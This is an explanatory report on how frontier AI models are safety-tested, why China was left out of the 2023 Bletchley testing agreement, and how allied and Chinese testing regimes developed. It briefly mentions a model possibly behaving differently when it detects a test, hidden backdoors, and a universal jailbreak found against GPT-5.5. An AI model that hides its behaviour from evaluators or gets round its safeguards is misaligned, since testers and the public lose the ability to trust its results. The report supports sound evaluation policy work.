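# China's Exclusion from AI Safety Testing Cooperation, and Whether Rival States Can Share Safety Measures

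## What is safety testing of frontier models, and what access does it need?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether such a model could cause serious harm, through what it can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Developers run these tests on their own models. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that run them too, sometimes before a model is released, which is called pre-deployment testing. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk but was not included in the next day's agreement on testing new models. Whether China and the United States could share any of this work depends partly on politics and partly on what a tester has to see and handle.

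The best-known tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Others measure safeguards, meaning the training that leads a model to refuse harmful requests and the filters (classifiers) that screen its inputs and outputs. A model's capability doesn't determine how well guarded it is, so a single number can't cover both.

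Testers also look at the model's own conduct, for instance whether it deceives them. This is probably the hardest thing to measure, because a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Apollo, an outside evaluator, found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worried that the model's awareness of the test might explain them (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

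No single method covers all of this. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, combines automated question sets, which give a quick reading, with in-depth probing by experts on a given threat. It also runs "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, an early statement of its methods, includes tests of agents, which are systems that make longer plans and use tools such as a web browser.

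### One evaluation from start to finish

In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is easy to follow because it is short and covers only one domain.

An evaluation starts from a threat model, a description of who might use the system to do harm and how. The tasks here imply an attacker who already knows of a software flaw or has a foothold in a company's network, and who leaves the rest of the attack to the model.

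Testers then choose tasks that stand in for that threat. One set was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to achieve increasingly serious results, from crashing the program to running any code on the target machine. The other task was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

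The testers then have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the simulated network, each with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). They switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models in the comparison so that refusals would not lower those models' scores.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It never reached the top of the ExploitBench ladder, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI also combined results from several benchmarks into one scale, using an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability. Each additional 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds of solving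 a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it about 91% of the time with 400 more points. Kimi K3's score had an unusually wide margin of error because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

In a full safety process, the score is then compared with a threshold, a level set beforehand at which the developer or a government has said it will act, perhaps by adding safeguards or delaying release. The published Kimi K3 assessment has no such threshold. It compares the model with other models, which is a weaker kind of finding because it ranks the model without establishing how much danger is too much.

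The last step is the report, which in this case came out on 23 July, a week after the model. Its caveats matter as much as its scores. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the goal, so success there shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems. CAISI's fuller, 21-page report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, covers capabilities, security and safeguards, uses the developer's own figures as well as independent tests, and describes the test setup in an appendix. Even a report this detailed does not certify that a model is safe. techUK (2024), a British trade association, described the UK institute's results as early warning signs rather than a judgement of "safe" or "unsafe", with the developer still deciding whether to release the model.

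### Why a low score may mean little

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, the chance that a tester misses this ability depends on the number of attempts. A tester who made only one attempt would have a 90% chance of seeing the model fail, and might then report that it cannot complete the attack. The chance of seeing no success is still 73% with three attempts and 35% with ten.

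Repeated attempts are the simplest part of elicitation. A model may fail because it refuses, because an instruction hidden from the tester forbids the topic, or because it lacks the right tools. Charnock and colleagues point out that scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and try again, can greatly change performance without any change to the model itself. They call a missed danger a false negative and attribute such misses in large part to testers' limited access and time.

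A model's success on a test is therefore stronger evidence about its abilities than its failure. Breaking into a test network shows that the model can break into that network, but failing shows only what it did with a particular setup and budget, and someone more patient may get further. High scores can also mislead, because the test may be easier than the real task or the answers may have been in the model's training data, but a false negative is usually the more serious error for a safety tester.

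### What each level of access allows

The lowest level of access is the public interface that any customer uses. Testers can find weaknesses there that ordinary users could exploit, but only after release, when harm may already have begun. The product's guardrails also hide how capable the underlying model is, and query limits may leave too little data for a statistically sound result.

Early access through an interface lets an outside tester look for dangerous capabilities and for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) while the developer can still change its plans. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access, meaning that the tester sees the model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes its written reasoning, but not its internals. Testers cannot try every prompt, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear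 only after a particular trigger.

A developer can go further and remove the safeguards, either by turning off the filters or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. If the model then fails a task, the failure is much more likely to reflect a real limit on its abilities. The tester also gets a better idea of the worst the model could do if somebody defeated its protections. The American models in the Kimi K3 comparison ran with their system-level filters off for this reason.

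Some tests draw on the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour. A restricted interface can provide part of this access, for example by showing testers the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a dangerous reply has a one in 10,000 chance, these probabilities can reveal it directly, while sampling would take thousands of tries. With full access, testers can also retrain the model to draw out abilities that prompting missed, alter its internal state in the middle of a task, or search that state for patterns associated with lying. Charnock and colleagues judge that this white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but poses the greatest security risk.

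Anyone can run and test an open-weight model without asking the developer for access, because the developer has published its trained parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says Moonshot's plan to release Kimi K3 in this form has commercial appeal because companies and governments could customise the model and run it on their own systems.

Even with a model's weights, a tester needs the developer's cooperation to learn what went into the training data, what the company's internal tests found, and which employees may use an unreleased model. The most sensitive material probably requires working on site, which also lets the tester study the model's internals while the weights stay on the company's own machines. Without such access, the tester relies on the developer's word. When METR, an American evaluation organisation, tested an OpenAI model, it received a statement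 that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This provided some assurance, but METR could not verify the claim from the statement alone.

The length of access limits what testers can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. The drawback of longer access is that the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

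### Why the work is sensitive

A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen must include a description of correct help. The tasks and answer key are therefore hazardous, and so are the transcripts, which may name specific organisms or record the exact prompts that got past a safeguard. Results are also sensitive. If they detail which systems a model can break into, a rival government can learn how strong the model is, and perhaps which of its own defences need attention first.

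Access also exposes trade secrets. An outsider may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from the word probabilities alone, and deeper access may allow the recovery of some of the weights. Testers who work for several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A malicious tester with access to a helpful-only model could also misuse it, for example to carry out a cyberattack.

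Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and escorted visits. That seems right when a court or an employer can punish the tester, but a non-disclosure agreement gives much less protection when the tester answers to a rival state.

Even a model's public interface lets other developers copy some of its abilities by training a newer model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models in "malicious campaigns", a charge that China called groundless.

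Washington's other main tool for keeping its lead is export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips and related technology in order to slow Chinese AI. The governance researcher Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory is what now limits Chinese computing power.

### How close Chinese models are to American ones

Chinese models trail by roughly half a year, though the estimate depends on the measure. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be level overall with an American model from December 2025, and on cyber tasks with one from February 2026. Results also vary greatly by task. Kimi K3, which was so far behind on cyberattacks, beat the leading American models in one evaluator's tests of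 front-end coding, according to Axios. A Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 5 October, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), put the gap at only 3 per cent, but that is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark and can't be converted into months. By late November the gap looked wide again on a broader index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 65 for the best public American model and 47 for the best Chinese one. All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can already try, so they exclude any that laboratories in either country are holding back.

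## Why did the 2023 testing agreement leave China out?

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, came closest to giving an official reason. At the closing press conference of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a journalist asked why he hadn't invited China to discuss model testing. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that Sunak defended including China in only part of the summit, saying it matched Britain's policy of engaging with Beijing where it could while guarding against risks. He didn't specify the risks, and Beijing gave no reason, so more specific explanations, such as secrecy, chip controls or party politics, all involve some inference.

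### What China signed on the first day

China and the United States were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to cooperate through existing international forums and further summits.

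In this text, the countries agreed that companies building unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for their safety, including through safety testing and evaluations. Their shared agenda also included evaluation metrics, testing tools and more expertise within government. So a day before the testing agreement, China had accepted in writing that frontier models need testing and that governments should be able to do some of it.

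Under the Declaration, governments would build their own policies and collaborate "as appropriate", and they recognised that their approaches might differ. None of them promised to test a particular model, open one to foreign testers or share test results.

The countries came closer to working together on science. They resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier AI safety, and they backed a report on the state of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that every country had committed to nominate experts for the report. China was therefore included in the shared assessment of the risks, but not in the plan to test for them.

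### What the second day's statement committed anyone to

The UK government published the testing agreement as a short document, *Safety Testing* (2023). It names ten states (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union, and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

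The agreement was a fairly loose political understanding. The document has no signatures, although people often call the participants signatories. Its heading is "Statement by the Chair", which means that Britain, as host, wrote up what the participants had "recognised" and "acknowledged". Nearly every undertaking about the future begins with "plan to" and carries a qualification such as "depending on their circumstances". There is no enforcement procedure and no penalty for doing nothing.

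The statement divides safety testing between developers and governments. Developers devise and run safety tests on their own models and fix the problems they find. Each government ensures, under its own laws, that someone outside the company also evaluates the frontier models developed in its country, before and after release. Governments work on this with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They plan to share the outcomes with countries where the model will be deployed, if they can do so safely and securely.

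Before an American model goes on sale in Japan, for example, the company tests it and the US government makes sure it is also evaluated externally, perhaps with British help. The US then plans to give Japan the outcome, unless it judges that too risky. Japan remains responsible for protecting its citizens and can run further checks, but the text does not entitle it to the model's weights, the test questions or even the full results.

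Including China would therefore have changed less than the dispute suggests. Under the same wording, China would have become responsible for ensuring that Chinese models were tested externally. In return, it would have had a weak claim to information about American models deployed in China, and the United States could still have withheld the test results on security grounds.

British ministers described firmer commitments from the companies. A week later, Scully (2023) told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* that participating companies had agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models. He also welcomed companies' commitments to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test models before deployment. The chair's statement contains no such promise, so these commitments presumably rested on separate assurances. Sunak had already thanked the companies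 on the day for agreeing to deepen "the privileged access that the UK has to their models". Much of the practical value lay in that access, which was a matter between the companies and particular governments.

### Was China in the room?

Early reports said that China missed the entire second day of the summit. *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, a Reuters story carried in the Inquirer, reported that China "was not present on Thursday". The Chinese science ministry contradicted this a day later, saying that its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the top-level meeting on 2 November.

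Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), the fullest account, reports that Britain had not listed Wu among the "like-minded" participants and that he was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. A British spokesperson declined to comment on the participation of individual countries, and the Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to London. An analysis from the same month, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), accepts that Wu was at the closed-door leaders' meetings and notes that nobody acknowledged it publicly at the time. The claim that he attended rests mainly on the Chinese ministry's word, but Britain did not deny it when it had an easy opportunity to do so.

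So Britain probably did not shut China out of the whole second day. It remains unclear whether Wu heard the discussion of testing, and whether anybody asked him to endorse the statement. The journalist who questioned Sunak assumed that Britain hadn't invited China to that discussion. Reuters instead assumed that China had a choice, and asked the Chinese ministry why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. The ministry declined to say.

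The best evidence of British intentions is a remark by Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, who told Bloomberg TV on 1 November that some sessions were for like-minded countries, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters also suggested that protocol played a part, since Wu was junior to others present, including the US vice president and the president of the European Commission. Wu's rank could explain the photograph but not the list of countries, because a state can support a statement whatever the rank of its delegate.

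### The dispute over inviting China

The British government initially presented the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported in September 2023, which left no obvious place for China. By then ministers were defending an invitation to Beijing, but Dowden said they were still "working through" what role China would have. Japan reportedly wanted democracies to agree a common position before including China, while American and EU officials had reservations about inviting it but left the decision to Britain.

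In a speech on 26 October, Sunak argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded and said that inviting it was right, though not easy.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the summit and said she was "deeply disturbed" by it (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep to anything agreed there. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that the government's approach to China "smells of appeasement". But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on China, thought the invitation was broadly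 good news, even though China might watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

Forrest and Devlin also reported, a week before the summit, that Chinese officials would attend the first day but not the second, which was for like-minded countries. The Guardian had already reported in September that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, picked up that story and condemned it. The two-part format therefore predated the testing statement's publication, and probably its final wording.

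China sent a fairly broad group to the summit. The UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the safety organisation Concordia AI and two large technology companies, Alibaba and Tencent. It doesn't show who attended which session. After the event, the invitation looked like a success for Sunak. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that he had withstood the controversy over it, helped by Elon Musk, who called Chinese involvement "essential".

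### What Beijing said it wanted

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for the country's overseas infrastructure programme. In the text released by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposed both "forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back and disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", which most readers would take to mean American export controls.

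In the same document, China called for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with stricter treatment for riskier systems. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* found this consistent with what the United States, Britain and the EU had proposed. It also noted that the official English version used "security" where earlier Chinese statements had used "safety". Both words translate the Mandarin *ānquán*, so the change may mean little, but it could reflect a shift towards more practical concerns.

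Wu kept to these themes at Bletchley, telling the opening session that China was willing to communicate more on the safe use of AI and wanted an "open, fair, and effective" international framework (Gale and Xing, 2023, *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*). He also defended the open release of models and said that every nation has the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as a reference to the chip controls (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

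Drexel saw two possible explanations for Beijing's stated concern about AI safety, and the public record from 2023 fits both. Chinese officials might really be worried about advanced AI, or joining the discussion might simply be a way to gain time for China to work on its own AI. He took as a possible sign of real worry a paper of 26 October in which several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, called for tighter regulation.

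Commentary in Chinese state media was much sharper than Wu's speech. A police-law expert told the Global Times that the "like-minded" countries were following Washington in forming a "small circle" of core allies. The China Daily accused Sunak of letting either domestic pressure or the United States decide his China policy.

### How well the explanations fit the record

The testing group looks like an existing Western-led circle with three additions, so leaving China out would not have required a separate decision. The list contains all seven members of the G7, the group of large advanced democracies, and the EU, which takes part in G7 meetings. Britain added only Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Sunak said the agreement built on the G7's Hiroshima process, which had just produced a code of conduct for AI developers, and on the Global Partnership on AI. China belongs to neither the G7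 nor the partnership.

China was one of 18 parties to the Bletchley Declaration, out of 29, that were missing from the testing statement. The others included India, Israel, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Formal alliances don't explain who was included. Türkiye belongs to NATO and the Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, yet neither was on the list. Singapore was, though it has no such treaty with Washington or London. It did have a working relationship with Britain, the summit's host. Its prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, joined remotely at Sunak's invitation, according to *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Singapore had signed agreements with Britain on emerging technologies and data earlier that year. Its communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced a direct partnership with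 the new British institute to build evaluation tools, in remarks included in the UK government's (2023) closing press release.

The closest thing in the statement to a test for partners is its reference to governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". A lack of capability might explain why Rwanda or Chile wasn't there, but it can't explain the absence of China, which was already one of the two main builders of frontier models. If Britain applied any such test to China, China must have failed it on interests. This is an inference from the text, but Dowden's remark about like-minded sessions directly supports it.

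National security was probably the most important reason. The participants wanted to test models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks", and good test material for such risks is itself hazardous. Sunak had argued in October that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security", and British policy already treated China as a source of those risks. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (Chatham House, 2023) cites the exclusion of Huawei from Britain's 5G network, a joint warning about China from the heads of the British and American security services in 2022, and a national strategy that described China as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". A British government with that view was unlikely to share tests for cyberattack or bioweapon skills with Beijing.

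Security is a good reason to keep Chinese officials away from the test material, but a weaker reason to keep China's name off a general statement that governments should arrange tests for models built at home. The statement obliged nobody to share secrets, and it allowed governments to withhold any result they couldn't share securely. Britain may have been thinking ahead to the closer cooperation it hoped would follow, including shared methods and staff exchanges, where Chinese participation would have been a real problem.

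Another possible reason is that companies would have held back if Chinese officials had been part of the arrangement. Britain's plan depended on private firms, mostly American, that had chosen to open their models to a friendly government. This explanation seems plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both welcomed the new institute in the government's press release, and neither mentioned China.

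The absence of a Chinese developer from the company list explains very little about why China was left out. Eight of the ten companies listed were American, and the other two were France's Mistral and Google DeepMind, if it counts as British. Seven of the states in the agreement therefore had no company on the list, so a government didn't need one to take part. Some of those states had firms at the summit, including Canada's Cohere, Germany's Aleph Alpha and South Korea's Naver, but attending didn't guarantee a company a place on the list. Alibaba and Tencent could have been asked, and their absence looks like another result of the decision about China rather than a cause of it.

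**Politics in London** fits the timing and staging better. Sunak faced a revolt from senior figures in his own party, and inviting China only for the first day let him say that it had signed the Declaration while avoiding a photograph of a Chinese official next to Western leaders. If Wu did attend the second day, the government's silence about it also suggests a political motive, since security alone wouldn't require Britain to hide his presence after letting him in. But no minister confirmed this motive in the documents from the time, and Sunak had already defied his critics' main demand by inviting China at all.

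The case for American pressure is weaker. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared a stage with Wu on the first day and said that competing nations "can and must search for global solutions to global problems". But in Britain's press release she promised that the American and British institutes would work "in lockstep", which gave Britain a strong interest in an arrangement the United States could accept. Chatham House noted that Britain was generally expected to align with the United States on China. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that the United States preferred to keep advanced AI for its allies and coordinate through small groups such as the G7. This evidence makes American influence likely, but it doesn't show that an American official asked Britain to leave China out.

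The US Department of Commerce tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 17 October 2023, too late to have caused the split, since the Guardian had reported China's partial invitation in September. The new rules updated a set imposed a year earlier, so the wider policy could still have shaped British thinking. In the short run, they created a risk that China would refuse to come. Chatham House warned on 30 October that Beijing seemed to be keeping open the option of a last-minute withdrawal, and Sunak said he couldn't be completely certain that China would attend, though it did. The controls also made deeper cooperation harder to imagine. Drexel described American policy as "something close to economic war" and thought that anyone who saw the two countries coming together at Bletchley had missed the larger picture.

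**China's own preferences** are the hardest to assess. Beijing did not object to testing in principle, since it had proposed its own testing system in October and accepted the Declaration's lines on evaluation. It had better reasons to dislike this statement. A group of governments with "aligned interests", built around the G7, resembled the exclusive groups that the Global AI Governance Initiative opposed. Endorsing the statement would also have meant accepting a text that Western governments and companies had shaped, in return for very little information about their models. China might well have refused if Britain had asked. But the documents from November 2023 don't show that Britain asked, and the Chinese ministry did not say it had turned the statement down when it had the chance.

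## How did two separate testing systems grow up after 2023?

The chair's statement of November 2023 left each government to arrange outside tests of the models built in its own country. Most of the governments in that agreement relied on technical institutes, which have experts but no power to stop a release, and then linked the institutes together. China relied on its cyberspace regulator, which already policed online content, so its official tests began with what a model might say to the public. The British and American institutes were more concerned with what a model might help someone do.

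### The allied testing network

On 21 May 2024, at the next AI summit, in Seoul, governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Their institutes met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists the founding members as the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

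Nine of those ten had taken part in the 2023 testing agreement. Germany and Italy no longer took part separately, though both belong to the European Union. Kenya, which builds no frontier models, was the only newcomer.

After a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but these reasons are too general to explain the choice. American influence seems a likelier reason. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, had already turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which also removed the word "safety", as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) notes. Britain's institute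 replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security".

CAISI remained the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. By the autumn of 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The change presumably follows President Trump's executive order telling agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Dinner 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*). The center's reports on Chinese models came out under the name CAISI.

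NIST's decision in May 2026 to widen the aims of its AI consortium may matter more for China than any of these titles. The consortium had grown to more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. It still works on measurement and on chemical and biological security, but MeriTalk reports that it now also promotes the use of American AI systems. Chinese institutions would find it harder to join an effort with that aim than one devoted to safety alone.

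### What the joint exercises found

Sharing test results, as governments planned in 2023, only works if a result from one institute means the same thing to another. Two testers can get different scores for the same model just because they elicit its capabilities differently. The allied testing network has tried to address this by having its members run joint tests and compare results.

Joint testing began before the San Francisco meeting, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial run on a single foundation model (a general model on which others build products). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a "proof-of-concept" that would begin to clarify how to test across borders.

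The next exercise tested models in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and an institute that tests only in English would miss this. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented in Paris in February 2025 as *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine of the network's ten members as participants, all except the United States, so the others could evidently do this kind of work without American testers.

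The network published results from tests of AI agents when it met in Vancouver in July 2025. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. According to UK AISI, the two models tested had an overall pass rate of about 40% in English. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for Model A and about 35% for Model B.

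In the earlier exercise on conversation, the best pass rates were around 99%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the exercises used different models and topics and some of the data sets were small. UK AISI treats the gap as a hint that agents are harder to make safe. That is plausible even without the figures, because a chatbot can pass by declining a request, while an agent may accept an innocent-looking job and only meet the harmful part several steps later.

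Safeguards were slightly stronger in English than in other languages on average, but for some models and kinds of risk they were about as strong or weaker. The testers also looked at how well language models judge the behavior of other models. This matters because a human can't read every step of thousands of agent runs.

The institutes met again in Seoul in July 2026 and issued a document on best practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces. China lost fairly little by missing this part of the network's work, because the reports are public and Chinese testers can copy the methods. But they lose a say in the design of the tests, and they miss the working relationships that come from arguing with foreign colleagues over the same results.

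### How much access developers gave

Early access to new models mattered more than any of this, and the companies controlled it. British ministers said in 2023 that companies had agreed to let Britain's new institute test models before deployment. By 2026 the institute was doing so, but on terms the companies largely set.

When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, it examined both the model's skill at cyberattacks and the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using that skill. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But UK AISI couldn't properly test that version.

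Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and adds that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute. That seems fair, although the test did some good, because OpenAI presumably wouldn't have fixed a flaw it didn't know about.

In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate their models before deployment, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). The 2023 statement had listed all three companies. NIST called the deals an expansion of its work with the leading laboratories.

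Until then, the Trump administration had preferred to leave the companies alone so that they could beat China. According to ABC Color, Anthropic's Mythos was a decisive factor in the change. Anthropic had given the model to a group of American companies but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding critical flaws in software. Competition with China had been an argument against testing American models, but that argument weakened once an American model looked dangerous to Americans.

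In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) signed another voluntary pledge, which Trump unveiled at a meeting with them. WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The evaluator doesn't have to be a government institute. No uniform rules govern such evaluators, who depend on the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, added that we may learn little from test results about how a model behaves in other settings.

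The access China missed was partial, and companies could narrow or withdraw it. Joining the 2023 statement wouldn't have secured that access, because the text didn't entitle any government to test another country's models.

### China's checks before public release

Chinese regulation focuses on the services that companies offer to the public. The binding rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, date from 2023. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the deciding factor is whether a company provides such a service in mainland China. A company that does may need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before launch. After launch, it has continuing duties such as controlling content and labelling AI-generated material.

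The detailed tests are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, according to a commercial guide from Tech Jacks Solutions. But its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a company that ignored it would presumably have to satisfy the regulator some other way.

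Many of the companies subject to the standard helped write it. The drafters include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, alongside several universities, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

To prepare for an assessment, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. The questions must cover every language and format the service supports, and all 31 risks on an official list. Eight of these risks concern violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include infringement of intellectual property, defamation, breaches of privacy and, for sensitive services such as medical advice, answers that are badly wrong or useless.

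Political and discriminatory content gets the most attention. Each risk in those two groups needs at least 50 questions, while any other needs only 20. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for the two groups and update it weekly. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* examined an earlier draft and found that the draft's prohibitions generally matched those in China's existing content rules.

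A model can pass only if at least 90% of its sampled answers are free of all 31 risks. The company also tests refusals, with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, when 300 questions are sampled from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions (285) and no more than 5% of the legitimate ones (15).

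The standard covers some parts of development that an outside test of a finished model would not. A company must sample a source before collecting training data from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company must also regularly inspect the model for backdoors and have a procedure for repeating its in-house safety assessment after important updates.

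But the standard barely covers the dangers that most worry the allied institutes. None of its 31 risks specifically concerns help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, though "endangering national security" might cover either. By contrast, DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the American company Scale AI developed with CAISI, measures how much a model would help someone with chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. FedScoop reports that the best of roughly 30 frontier models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and that models still answered most questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use.

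The pass mark would also suit these dangers poorly. A 90% threshold lets one answer in ten contain a listed risk, which a regulator might tolerate for insults or copyright violations but not for instructions to make a pathogen. A high refusal rate on prepared questions also does not show how a model will respond to a determined attacker. UK AISI's experts needed hours of work to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, and a sample of 300 questions could easily miss that kind of weakness.

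It is also uncertain how strictly Beijing applies the standard. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, doubts that the stricter measures are easy to enforce when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

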